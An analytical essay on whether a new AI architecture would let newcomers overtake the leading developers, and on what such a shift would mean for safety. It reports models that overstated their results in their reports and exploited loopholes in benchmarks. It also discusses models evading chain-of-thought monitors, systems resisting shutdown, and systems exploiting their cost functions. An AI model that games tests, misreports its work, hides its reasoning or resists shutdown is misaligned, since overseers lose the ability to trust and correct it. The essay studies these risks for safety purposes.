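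Most of the observations from 2024 still hold in December 2026. A few companies share the top places, the transformer is still the dominant design, and closed models still lead open ones. The courts have not decided when developers may train on copyrighted work. Anthropic settled claims over pirated books for $1.5 billion (*Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*, The Rio Times, 2026), a sum few start-ups could have paid.

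Azoulay and colleagues thought the best chance of an open market was for one "rogue" technology giant to give its models away to weaken its rivals. Meta was then the obvious candidate, but the best open-weight models now come from Chinese developers.

The prediction also concerns how many companies will lead more than which ones. Azoulay and colleagues allow that the decisive assets may not have appeared yet. A small group would still dominate in that case, but it could include companies that did not exist when the paper was written. OpenAI and Anthropic are fairly young. Neither began with a cloud business, and each got much of its computing power through deals with larger companies. In Teece's terms, computing therefore looks partly generic, because a newcomer with enough money or a promising enough model can rent it, though customers' trust and years of feedback are harder to acquire.

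A company's existing assets can also lead it to choose the wrong version of a new technology. Wu and colleagues show this with a mathematical model in which an established firm chooses between two new technologies. One is less promising but uses what the firm already owns, while the other is better but makes those assets less valuable. An entrant has no such assets, so it picks the better technology. The established firm may rationally pick the worse one and invest heavily in it.

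Kodak and NCR, a cash register company, both adapted new technology to suit their existing businesses. Kodak invented the first digital camera in 1975, and by the early 1990s digital technology accounted for 40 to 50 per cent of its patents. But its products then included Photo CD, which required customers to shoot on film and have a shop scan the negatives onto a disc. That kept Kodak's film factories and photo shops busy. NCR bought an early computer maker and had it replace binary arithmetic with decimal, partly because, in one engineer's words, "when you talked about a binary machine, you scared our salesmen".

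A leading AI developer would face the same temptation with any design that did not suit its data centres or its chatbot. A looped transformer would suit both, so the developer would have little reason to hold back. But if a world model for controlling robots suited neither, as it might not, the developer would be tempted to add a small one to a language model and treat the problem as solved.

### Paying to keep an entrant out

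The established firm could pay to make sure no rival gets the new design, rather than wait for it to arrive. Gilbert and Newbery's 1982 model, mentioned earlier as an exception to the argument that incumbents invest too little, shows why this can be worth a great deal.

Suppose an inventor auctions exclusive rights to a new design. As in the earlier example, the incumbent earns 12 a year if it keeps the market to itself and 4 if it has to compete, so it will pay up to 8 to keep an entrant out. If the entrant would also earn 4, it will bid at most 4, and the incumbent can win by bidding just above that.

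The incumbent would win the design even if it never meant to use it. If it earns 10 a year from its old product and would earn only 4 once the entrant had the new design, then shelving the design is worth 6 a year to the incumbent. That is more than the 4 a year the entrant would earn from it.

The result doesn't depend on these particular numbers. Call the single seller's profit *M* and, if the two firms compete, the incumbent's profit *I* and the entrant's profit *E*. The incumbent will pay up to *M* − *I* and the entrant up to *E*, so the incumbent bids more whenever *M* is greater than *I* + *E*. This is usually true, because competition lowers prices and leaves the two firms with less total profit than one would earn alone. The incumbent loses its advantage when the new design is so good that it makes the old product worthless, since both firms would then bid the full 12.

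Uncertainty weakens the result further. In the auction, the incumbent knows that its rival will buy the design if it does not, whereas research may produce no design at all. The earlier calculation with *p*, the chance that a rival succeeds, applies here, except that a rival's success now leaves the incumbent with 4 instead of nothing. Getting the design is therefore worth 2 + 6*p* to the incumbent, which exceeds the entrant's 4 only if *p* is above one third. Below that, the incumbent's reluctance to replace its own product, which Arrow and Reinganum described, outweighs its fear of competition.

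The two sides may also disagree about whether an untested idea will work. If the founders of a start-up give their idea a 20 per cent chance, it is worth 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 to them. A leading developer that agreed would pay up to 0.2 × 8 = 1.6, so they could make a deal. If the developer's own engineers put the chance at 5 per cent, it would offer at most 0.4, and the founders would refuse. With these profits, the developer can offer enough only if its estimate of the chance is more than half the founders'. Kasper's engineers would have bid nothing, because they judged Canon's aligner a mere copy.

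Several companies now share the lead in the AI market, which both weakens and strengthens a developer's incentive to buy out an entrant. The buyer would pay the whole cost, while its rivals would get part of the benefit. But it would also get a design that its rivals lacked, and in a close race that may be the better reason to buy.

### Using AI to do AI research

An AI developer's main product can help design its own successor, an advantage few industries have had. Mergenthaler's fonts, for example, were no use for designing the next typesetting machine. In *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes that the vast majority of people he meets at leading laboratories and around Silicon Valley now code entirely through AI systems. He concludes that AI can already automate a major part of AI research. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol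 autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, OpenAI's researchers use Sol throughout development, from fixing training systems to running experiments. The Decoder also reports that Sol carried out Luna's post-training, the later stage of training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant.

If these tools speed up research, the company with the best tools should pull further ahead. Suppose a leader's internal model makes its researchers twice as productive and an entrant's makes its staff one and a half times as productive. In a year the leader does 24 months' worth of work and the entrant does 18, before counting the difference in staff size. The leader can use some of that margin to explore unfamiliar designs.

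The best evidence for such a speed-up comes from Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*. *TasteVal* was designed to measure how well a model chooses experiments, separately from how well it writes code. On eight open-ended AI research tasks, the model under test designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while the same coding agent always ran the experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts and compared models with the best human attempt at each task. Claude Opus 5.5 used its computing power for experiments 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempts. By their measurements, this efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

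A test that Epoch AI published in the same month, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), points the other way. Epoch asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent one by human researchers. The first two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had never seen the human method, and each spent thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both wrote reports that overstated their results. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task, even though they already knew of the human method.

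The two findings are compatible because TasteVal rewards reaching an answer with few wasted experiments, whereas Epoch's task required an idea that was not in the literature. Smaller tests show the same split. In *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, a post on the forum LessWrong, models tried to beat the fastest known recipe for training a small image classifier to 94 per cent accuracy on one chip. Claude Fable 5 took the record, though according to the post's title it also exploited loopholes in the task. Prime Intellect, an AI start-up, ran a contest in which models had to improve a training method without internet access. The models differed greatly in which experiments they chose and how carefully they ran them, but no run produced a fundamentally new method, and all the winning ingredients resembled published ones.

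AI models also have difficulty choosing among research ideas. In Anthropic's TASTE test (unrelated to TasteVal), a model is given 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and has to pick the one in each pair that experienced researchers preferred. Anthropic estimates that a human researcher would agree with the answers 77 per cent of the time. Claude Fable 5 scored 60 per cent at its highest effort, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

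On this evidence, automated research will help a leading developer more after someone has found a new architecture than before. Once a start-up publishes a design or a departing engineer describes it, the leader still has to reproduce it, tune it and make it work at a larger scale. Current models are good at that work. The Decoder reports that Anthropic describes Claude as able to handle the incremental work between major paradigm shifts. Leaders could then copy a rival's design in months, where Xerox took almost eight years, and the models' weak results on invention would matter less. The models are also improving quickly, so those results may soon be out of date.

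The best reply is that the leading developers sell these same models to anyone who pays. A start-up can rent Claude Opus 5.5, the model that beat the experts in TasteVal, and use it to work on one unfamiliar design while a leader's researchers are busy with the next version of their product. Some entrants, such as Mirendil and Noeri, are built on automating research, so they get a better tool when Anthropic or OpenAI releases a better model, without paying for its training.

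This reply has force, but the leaders have somewhat better access to the models than their challengers do. They use their strongest models before releasing them, and some they never release. They pay only the cost of running a model, while customers pay the retail price. They can also refuse to sell to a rival, as Anthropic did in August 2025 when it cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, saying that OpenAI's staff had broken its terms of service. A small start-up would have fewer alternatives than OpenAI did.

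A start-up that lost access could turn to an open-weight model, perhaps six months behind if the gap that Epoch measured in cybersecurity also applies to research. If efficiency doubles every three months, that model would be about a quarter as efficient. This would be a serious handicap for a team competing to run the most experiments, but would matter much less to one whose main asset is an idea that the leaders have dismissed.

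### Buying into the entrants

A leader that cannot invent or copy a new design can try to buy the company that has it, as often happens. *The Other Disruption*, by Joshua Gans, draws on his study with Matt Marx and David Hsu of more than 50 years of start-ups in automatic speech recognition. New companies introduced most of the technologies that began as cheap, inferior products and then improved, but those companies typically eventually sold themselves to established firms or cooperated with them. One of them, Vlingo, launched an app to prove that people would use its software, competing with the companies it hoped to supply. Nuance, the leading firm in the field, later bought Vlingo.

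AI companies have done the same. Google bought DeepMind in 2014. Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019, and Google and Amazon have both put billions into Anthropic. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of the start-up Inflection and paid to license its models, without buying the company. Google made a similar arrangement with Character.AI that year, which brought back Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer. Established firms have also already invested in some of the newer entrants. Google's venture capital arm, GV, backed Flapping Airplanes, and the venture arms of Microsoft and Nvidia backed Inception.

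These deals differ in how much they protect a leader. Buying a start-up outright gives the leader the new design and the people who understand it. A minority stake makes the leader money if the start-up succeeds, but it does not put the leader back at the frontier. Google and Amazon have made a great deal of money from their shares in Anthropic, but Anthropic still competes with Google's models.

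Acquisitions also work worst for the kind of change Henderson and Clark described. *The Other Disruption* warns that a firm that buys a new product architecture often cannot move it into its main business, because its teams and methods fit the old one. Polaroid kept its digital imaging unit separate from the rest of its research and failed to make the change. Fujifilm succeeded after putting its digital units inside the main research division, where they had more standing. A leading AI developer that bought a start-up for its architecture would have to let the newcomers change how its main models are built, much as Mergenthaler did with the engineers it hired.

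The start-up also has to be willing to sell, which probably depends on how much of the market its founders expect to win. In the pre-emption arithmetic, if the new design would leave both companies in business, they earn 12 together but only 8 as competitors, so they can agree on a price that shares the extra 4. If the founders expect to take the whole market, they will ask for the full 12, and the leader gains nothing by paying it. Leaders should therefore buy useful improvements more often than the designs that threaten them most. Regulators may also object. Britain's competition authority decided in 2024 that it could review Microsoft's hiring of the Inflection staff as a merger, although it let the deal stand.

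## Three views of what a change would do to safety

A leading developer could copy or buy a new design in time, keep its customers, and still end up less able to tell what its models are doing. The economics of innovation doesn't settle whether this would happen, because a company's profits and its safety methods depend on different things. Some researchers expect safety methods to fail even if the companies survive. A more hopeful argument is that safety norms will spread to whoever leads next. A few prominent scientists think the right change would make AI safer than it is now.

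### The company survives but its methods fail

The best-known warning is a 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues, some of whom worked at the leading companies. It lists four ways that developers could lose chain-of-thought monitoring. One is new architectures, and the other three come from training. Heavy reinforcement learning may pull a model's writing away from ordinary English. Rewarding the reasoning directly may teach the model to make its reasoning look good. Rewarding the final answer can do the same indirectly, because the same weights produce both. A developer could in principle avoid these three by training differently. But a model built to reason in its internal numbers might not need to put its thoughts into words, however carefully the developer trained it.

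The loss might be only partial. Korbak and colleagues point out that models tend to write out their reasoning even on tasks easy enough to do without it. Models could keep this tendency under a new architecture that no longer required them to write out their reasoning on harder tasks, so a monitor might still catch a good deal of misbehaviour. The tendency is a weaker protection than the requirement, though, because a model that knew it was being watched might learn to override it.

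In a talk later that year, Korbak (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, called a move away from transformers "probably most worrying" of the four. He also said the field had been lucky. Ten years earlier, researchers had expected AI agents to reason in long lists of numbers, which would have left overseers with only the agents' behaviour to judge. In September 2026, after a news report that OpenAI had built its Astra model with a new architecture that could make its reasoning harder to monitor, the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt said that this, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date", according to Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*

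At least one leading developer has said openly that its safety work depends on the present approach. Google DeepMind's plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), lists "current paradigm continuation" as its first core assumption. The company defends this partly on practical grounds, since it wants measures it could put in place at any time, and nobody can do that for a system that doesn't exist yet. This is a sensible way to set priorities, but it means that a paradigm shift would leave the company with a plan written for a different kind of system.

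Some writers think the loss would go much further than monitoring. *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*, a post from the online AI safety community, argues that findings about language models need not hold for a later, more powerful kind of AI, just as nobody would expect findings about the hand-written opponents in a video game from 2000 to hold for a language model. People call both "AI", but they work differently inside. Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of AI modelled on the brain, expects such a shift. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he argues that aligning the resulting systems will be much harder than most researchers who focus on language models believe.

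This argument is weaker for a looped transformer, which has far more in common with today's models than a language model has with a hand-written game character. Most findings about today's models should at least be worth testing on a looped transformer. The argument is much stronger for a system that learns differently and from different data.

### How a safety team could miss the change

Henderson and Clark studied manufacturers, so applying their theory to AI safety is an inference, but the resemblance is close. The car maker whose new bonnet shook had methods that worked on ordinary steel, "although no one knew quite why", so its engineers could not check whether thinner steel still met the conditions those methods depended on.

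Safety teams also build routines around a stable design. For example, they may limit the model's written reasoning in tests to a length that was once enough to bring out its full abilities. They may monitor the chain of thought because models used to plan there. Reviewers may check the monitor's results but not the network's layers, because the layers had not changed for years. The team that alters the network may not meet regularly with the team that runs the monitor.

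These routines can keep producing reassuring numbers after they have stopped working. Suppose a model cheats on 10 tasks in every 1,000 and writes down its plan in 9 of those 10 cases. A monitor that catches every written plan flags 9 tasks per 1,000. The company then adopts a design that reasons more internally. The new model cheats just as often but writes down its plan in only 4 of 10 cases, so the monitor flags 4 tasks per 1,000. Cheating appears to have fallen by more than half on the company's chart. To find the error, someone would have to retest the monitor on cases where they already knew the model had cheated.

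A safety team may also get less warning than a manufacturer. The bonnet shook during testing, and Kasper's customers complained about its aligner. If a monitor misses a hidden plan, the team might not find out until the plan causes the harm the monitor was meant to prevent.

Unlike the car maker, safety researchers know why chain-of-thought monitoring works and have published the explanation, so the inference is weak for this method. Korbak and colleagues also recommend that developers weigh the loss of monitoring before adopting a new architecture, and record the decision in the system card, the safety document that accompanies a release. The danger is greater for methods whose success nobody can fully explain. Training for good behaviour is probably one of these, since a model trained on a limited set of examples usually behaves well in situations the examples did not cover, and researchers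 cannot say exactly when it will stop doing so.

### Norms that outlive the companies

The second view is that safety practices can spread beyond the company that invented them. If Anthropic or OpenAI lost the lead, its practices could still reach the new leader through people, customers, shared standards and the law. So far, the support for this view is mostly argument rather than evidence, and each route has a weakness.

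*Staff* take their habits with them when they change employers. A start-up that wants to train a frontier model needs people who have done it before, most of whom learned the work at a leading developer. They will know how to test for dangerous abilities and may think it odd to release a model without doing so. The expert endorsers of Korbak and colleagues' paper included John Schulman of Thinking Machines and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence, two former OpenAI researchers who had moved to newer companies. But people who leave to pursue a rival technical idea are not a random sample, and some may have left because they found their old employer too cautious. Henderson and Clark's theory also suggests that any procedures departing staff bring with them may suit only the old design.

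*Customers* can demand safety from any supplier. A hospital or a factory will want evidence that a system is reliable, however it works. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, says it will develop applications where "reliability, controllability, and safety really matter", including industrial process control, robotics and healthcare. But customers pay to protect themselves. A bank has good reason to refuse an AI agent that might delete its records, but little reason to pay extra for a model that would refuse to help a stranger make a biological weapon, because the bank would bear almost none of the harm.

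*Shared standards* make good practice easy to copy. Once a few companies have agreed on how to measure something and where to publish the result, a newcomer can adopt the method without having to invent it, and it becomes noticeable if the newcomer doesn't. Korbak said in his 2025 talk that system cards from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun to discuss monitorability. A standard is more likely to remain useful after a change of design if it specifies a result, such as showing that an overseer can detect sabotage, and leaves the method open. A rule that a monitor must read the chain of thought would be of little use for a model that doesn't write one.

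Agreeing to a standard is also easier than following it. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki co-wrote the 2025 paper. Constantin (2026) notes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that the paper asked developers to report the kind of change that researchers now suspect in Astra. Kahn (2026) reports in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* that Pachocki says OpenAI remains committed to keeping its models' reasoning interpretable.

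*Law* applies to companies whether or not they agree to it. Of the four routes, only law can compel a developer with careless staff and indifferent customers. However, legislatures usually decide which developers to cover by size or computing power, and a new method might make these poor measures of danger.

The hardest case for this view is a small group that needs none of these connections. *Foom & Doom 1*, the companion to Byrnes's post, describes an old scenario, associated mainly with the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which a small team with very little computing power builds a system that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or perhaps months. Such a team might hire nobody from a leading developer, sell nothing before the system became superintelligent and stay below every legal threshold. Norms would not have time to spread to it. If a new method instead needed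 years of growth, large data centres and paying customers, its inventors would encounter all four routes as they developed it.

### LeCun's case for safety by design

On both of these views, present safety methods are worth preserving. Yann LeCun thinks they are a poor foundation. On slides for a talk at Harvard, LeCun (2024) wrote that AI systems should be controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". Fine-tuning, the later training that teaches a language model to behave well, makes bad answers less likely but doesn't rule any out.

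LeCun's alternative is the planning with a world model described earlier. The system scores each predicted result and carries out the sequence of actions with the best score. Designers can add guardrails, which are limits that no plan may break. A warehouse robot's objective might be to move a box, with a limit on its speed near people. If the quickest route would take it past somebody at full speed, the robot discards that plan before it moves. A language model that writes its next action one token at a time does not have to make such a check. In a lecture reported by Brown University (2026), LeCun said that choosing actions without being able to predict their consequences "might be dangerous". According to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, he has compared the work ahead with making aircraft safe, which would mean careful engineering and regulation.

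The best objection concerns what to write in the part of the system that calculates costs, which LeCun's 2022 design paper calls the intrinsic cost module. The module works a little like an animal's inborn drives. It produces a single number for the system's "discomfort". Engineers fix the module permanently so that the system cannot change it by learning. The paper suggests drives such as hunger (a low battery), pain and curiosity, along with social drives such as pleasure in human company and dislike of human pain.

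Byrnes (2023) argues in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that the first group of drives works against human control. A capable system that wants to avoid a low battery has a reason to make sure nobody can stop it from recharging. One that wants novelty has a reason to resist people who would keep it on dull work. Deleting these drives wouldn't solve the problem, because the system may need curiosity to learn, and almost any goal gives it some reason to gain power and avoid being switched off.

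The social drives are even harder, because nobody knows how to write "care about people" as a formula. Byrnes tries to fill in the missing detail by supposing that engineers might pay people to label whether the humans in video frames look happy, train a network to predict those labels, and freeze that network inside the cost module. The system could then score very well by keeping people strapped to beds on a heroin drip while they thanked it. It might also discover that certain odd textures in a film fool the scoring network, and make such films for itself. Freezing the network does not prevent this, because a planner that searches for the actions with the lowest cost is also, in effect, searching for mistakes in how the cost was defined.

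*H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, a reply to Byrnes, proposes changes to LeCun's design that might meet these objections. Byrnes thinks a solution is possible in principle, since something in the human brain produces kindness. But LeCun's claim is much more convincing for machines whose dangers engineers can measure, such as speed, heat and force, than for a general-purpose system that invents new technology. AMI Labs' first markets mostly involve measurable dangers, so we would learn little from early success there about the safety of general-purpose systems.

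### Bengio's honest predictor

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, wants to remove goals from the central part of the system. He founded a non-profit laboratory, LawZero, to develop what he calls Scientist AI. Its core is a Predictor that takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. In an interview with 80,000 Hours recorded in April 2026, he said that the plan changes the training objective and how the data is presented, but reuses today's neural networks and most of the methods for training them. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) nevertheless calls the safety bet "architectural". The word fits the economists' meaning better than the engineers', because the plan mainly changes what the network is for and how it connects to the rest of the system.

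A language model learns to continue text as a person would, and people flatter, deceive and try to stay alive. Bengio's training data would label almost every sentence as a claim somebody made, and only a small set, such as checked proofs and direct measurements, as fact. When the Predictor reads that someone called the Earth flat, its training forces it to explain why that person said so and to give a probability that the Earth is flat. A belief shared within a group may explain the remark better than a flat Earth does. Because claims and facts are labeled differently in the data, a user can later ask what is true as well as what a person would say.

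The other safeguard is that training never rewards the Predictor for what happens after someone uses its answers. Bengio and his co-authors compare finding a harmful plan to finding a needle in a haystack, which takes a signal that the search is getting closer, and training doesn't provide that signal. When the system is in use, a guardrail uses the Predictor to estimate how much more likely a given harm becomes if the system acts or answers than if it stays silent. If the increase is above a set limit, the system gives no answer.

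Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, turn this into a theorem. In simplified form, it says:

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

If all the Predictors that random initial settings could produce are grouped by their score on the training objective, *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group. *C* is the largest factor by which training could raise that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. These numbers are illustrative, because the theorem doesn't give values for *R* or *C*.

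The case for a small *R* is that serious harm would take many coordinated errors. If a plan succeeds only when the guardrail wrongly passes 30 particular actions, and each error has an independent chance of one in ten, the chance of all 30 is one in 10³⁰. But a single hidden goal inside the network could cause all 30 errors together, and then the chances could not simply be multiplied. Bengio and colleagues reply that networks with such a goal are still rare, and that training does not directly favour them. A sceptic can answer that training might favour them by accident, for instance if the mechanisms a network uses to predict cunning people also made it easy for the network to become cunning. The theorem accounts for this possibility through *C*, but somebody still has to show that *C* is small in a real training run.

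The paper also leaves out the practical dangers of people misusing an honest Predictor, honest mistakes caused by too little data, and agents that developers build on top of the Predictor. Agents matter most commercially, because customers want AI that does things. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that he is extending the mathematics to agents. One could ask the Predictor which action would probably achieve both a user's goal and a safety goal, and then take that action. He acknowledges that a clever agent might search for actions that the guardrail misjudges. To prevent this, he would have the Predictor also estimate how reliable its answers are, and reject any question where the estimated reliability is low.

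A predictor without goals could also give dangerous advice. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* gives the example of asking one how to cure cancer and getting a plan that begins with building an AI agent. The guardrail is supposed to catch this, since giving an answer counts as an action that could cause harm, but to do so it would have to predict what the agent would do. The same post argues that agents make better scientists because they can seek out the information they need.

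Time may be the most serious obstacle. LawZero had raised about $35 million by the time of the interview, while a frontier model would cost billions, according to the interviewer, Rob Wiblin. Bengio said that people at the leading companies concentrate on small changes to their current methods because competition is so fierce. Henderson and Clark would predict something similar of firms with a dominant design. Wiblin suggested that a company losing with the current method would have more reason to gamble on LawZero's. The Predictor could also reach the market in a smaller role, as a check on other companies' agents. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends this use alongside independent verification, so that safety would not depend on the Predictor alone.

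### Could hidden reasoning be easier to read?

One version of the hopeful view holds that latent reasoning, which the first view treats as the main threat, could make models easier to oversee. Its supporters expect written reasoning to become unreadable anyway as training intensifies, leaving overseers to decipher a private code spread over many interdependent tokens. A latent reasoner might instead pack a whole thought into one list of numbers. If interpretability researchers learned to translate such lists, they might learn more from them than from the text the model would have written. Training a model to give more polite answers might also distort its thinking less, because its thoughts would no longer resemble its answers.

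This would replace a method that works now with one that nobody has yet made reliable. Anyone can read a chain of thought today without special tools. One list of numbers could hold several thoughts at once, which would make it harder to translate, and a poor translator might produce fluent sentences that were wrong. The argument for switching becomes stronger if written reasoning decays into code that people can't read, which Korbak and colleagues agree could happen. A developer that switched for safety before then would lose readable reasoning earlier than it otherwise might. Korbak and colleagues also suggest studying hybrid designs, which would use some latent reasoning but keep part of the process visible.

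### The facts that would decide between them

The importance of each view depends partly on whether a new method would need as much computing power as the leaders have. If it would not, a small team might reach the frontier before any norm or law applied to it. The history of AI can show whether earlier technical changes brought new companies to the front or left the old ones there.

If the leaders keep their lead, the first view depends on which safety methods still work on a different architecture and whether a developer would give up an efficient design to keep its models readable. If newcomers take over, the outcome depends more on whether they adopt safety practices voluntarily and, if they don't, whether the law covers them.

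## Whether a new method would need the leaders' computing power

The leading developers' computing power will remain an advantage if the next method of building AI improves with scale, as the transformer did. A start-up might still build such a method first if it works well enough on a small budget, but could be behind again a year later.

### Where past efficiency gains came from

Researchers compare two training methods by how much computing power each needs to reach the same result. If an old method takes 1,000 units and a new one takes 100, the new one has a gain of 10. In 2024, Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimated that the computing power needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, for a total gain of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Forecasters often assume such gains are the same for every budget.

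Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by comparing transformers with the long short-term memory network (LSTM), a standard design for language before 2017. An LSTM reads text in order and carries a compressed memory of it forward. They first replaced a small transformer's modern components with older ones, one at a time. Most of the modern components gave less than a twofold gain. All the changes together, including the switch from an LSTM to a transformer, gave a 7.9-fold gain, although multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7-fold.

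They then trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes, up to 29 million learned numbers, and measured how fast each design's errors fell as computing increased. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extending the curves gives about a 77-fold gain at 2017 training budgets and a 352-fold gain at 2023 budgets, the latter even for an early style of transformer. By contrast, a transformer without four of the later refinements improved with scale at almost the same rate as a modern one, so the benefit of those refinements stayed about the same at every size.

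Gundlach and colleagues found one other change whose benefit grew with scale, a 2022 correction to how developers divide a budget between a larger network and more text. It gave a 3.7-fold gain at 2023 budgets. The remaining changes together gave a 2.6-fold gain, and 352 × 3.7 × 2.6 gives a total of roughly 3,360. Because the gains multiply, their shares are calculated from logarithms, and the two changes that depend on scale account for 88 per cent of the total. A laboratory that had stayed at a very small budget would have gained only about 20-fold over the same period, less than it got from better chips.

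Much of the apparent stream of inventions may therefore have been one invention, the transformer, used with ever larger computing budgets. The size of the effect is uncertain because the test models were thousands of times smaller than the leading models of 2023, and extending a curve that far turns a small error in its slope into a large error in the estimate. Nobody has spent years tuning large LSTMs, so better tuning might narrow their gap with the transformer. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives the transformer a 10- to 50-fold gain at large scale.

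Another popular design, the *mixture-of-experts* model, seems to follow the same pattern. It uses only part of its network for each token. Gundlach and colleagues counted it as a fixed twofold gain, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which the gain grows with computing power. One study estimates a sevenfold gain and the other a 20-fold gain, at different scales, so they agree more on the direction of the effect than on its size.

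Better data may also account for much of the progress. In 2019 OpenAI spent about $43,000 to train GPT-2, and a recent hobbyist project called nanochat matched it on reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, suggests that this 600-fold saving might come from cheaper hardware (6x), better learning methods (5x), software tuned to the chips (2.5x), and better training text (8x). These are rough guesses, but Epoch AI also says in *The least understood driver of AI progress* that data quality may explain most of what people call algorithmic progress.

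The evidence above supports the view that the leaders' computing power would keep its value, but it comes mainly from a single change of architecture, the move to the transformer. The transformer suited large budgets partly because it lets chips process a whole passage in parallel during training. A method designed to learn from little data might not allow this.

### Byrnes's argument from the brain

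Steven Byrnes expects the next big change to reduce the need for computing power. The human brain learns languages, invents sciences and runs companies without a data centre, so some learning algorithm can do these things with far less computing power than a data centre provides. He thinks this algorithm is fairly simple, because the instructions for building a brain have to fit in the genome. Most of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, also seems to repeat one basic circuit about 100 million times. Nobody yet knows how that circuit learns. If somebody found out, the measured relationship between computing power and performance in today's models would be of little use for predicting how the new system would perform.

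Byrnes guesses that a system with human-level ability and speed could be both trained and run on something like one gaming graphics card. He estimates that training would take less than a thousandth of the computing that developers used for language models in 2022. He thinks that once such a method did anything impressive, it might reach superintelligence after zero to 30 person-years of further research, which would take at most two years. Tens of thousands of groups around the world could then afford to build such a system.

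He bases part of his case on his reading of the history of language models. He credits better learning methods with a less than tenfold gain since 2018, not counting the transformer and the 2022 correction. He infers that people get close to a method's limit soon after they find it, so a new method would not need thousands of person-years of refinement. He doesn't consider the analogy strong evidence.

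A common objection is that somebody would have found such a valuable method by now. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare when a lot of money is at stake, though he mentions wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin as ideas that could have come years earlier. He also suggested that the Riemann hypothesis, then unproved, might have an elegant solution nobody had found. In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic proved it using Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. A leader's own AI might therefore find the brain's algorithm first. Byrnes expects language models to remain research tools in that search, and Epoch's test, in which models failed to reinvent a recent training method, gives his view some support.

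Critics also doubt Byrnes's estimate that the system would need only one gaming card. The brain has about 100 trillion connections between neurons. If each one corresponds to a learned number that takes up one byte, the system needs 100 terabytes of memory. A top gaming card has 32 gigabytes, so the system would need more than 3,000 of them. They would cost less than about $10 million, which a well-funded start-up could easily afford. Even if Byrnes's estimate is too low by a factor of thousands, he could still be right that a small company could build the system.

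Other critics point out that several newer designs, including state-space models, have matched the transformer without clearly beating it, which suggests that all of them face the same limit. Byrnes can answer that the limit comes from the general approach they share. Language models' progress is harder for him to explain. In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* (2026), he withdrew his earlier prediction that they would "plateau" and admitted that their abilities would probably have surprised him. He still thinks they will never match people at some kinds of thinking, especially in areas that no training data covers.

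Even if Byrnes is right about the cost, data centres would still be useful. He expects a brain-like system to surpass people partly by having more neurons, running faster and working as many copies at once, all of which take computing power. A leader that learned the method early enough could run far more copies than the method's inventor.

### What a billion dollars buys

One entrant, AMI Labs, raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $3.5 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). Another, Flapping Airplanes, raised $1 billion in October at a valuation of $6 billion, according to Stanciuc's *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B* (2026). The table shows how many arithmetic operations $1 billion buys a company that spends it over two years renting Nvidia's H100 chips.

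| Step | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Money for computing | Half the total; staff, data and offices take the rest | $500 million |
| Chip-hours | $2.74 per chip per hour | 182 million, or about 10,400 chips running for two years |
| Work per chip-hour | 10¹⁵ operations a second at best, 40% of that in practice | 1.44 × 10¹⁸ operations |
| Total computation | Chip-hours × work per chip-hour | 2.6 × 10²⁶ operations |
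| Final training run | One fifth of the total; experiments use the rest | 5 × 10²⁵ operations |

The price comes from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), which also gives a median advertised price of $3.53. At that price the company would get 22 per cent less computation. It might also have to wait, since SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* lists H100 rentals without a contract as sold out from February to April 2026. The newer B200 chip cost $3.68 an hour in April and does a little over twice as much arithmetic as an H100, so the same money would buy about 1.7 times as much computation, though leaders can rent or buy newer chips too.

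A final run of 5 × 10²⁵ operations would have been enormous in 2023, about two and a half times the size of the one that produced GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model that year. But by December 2025 the largest data centre could do more than 20 runs the size of GPT-4's in a month, according to Lee (2025), *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*. It could do all the computing in the start-up's two-year budget in less than three weeks.

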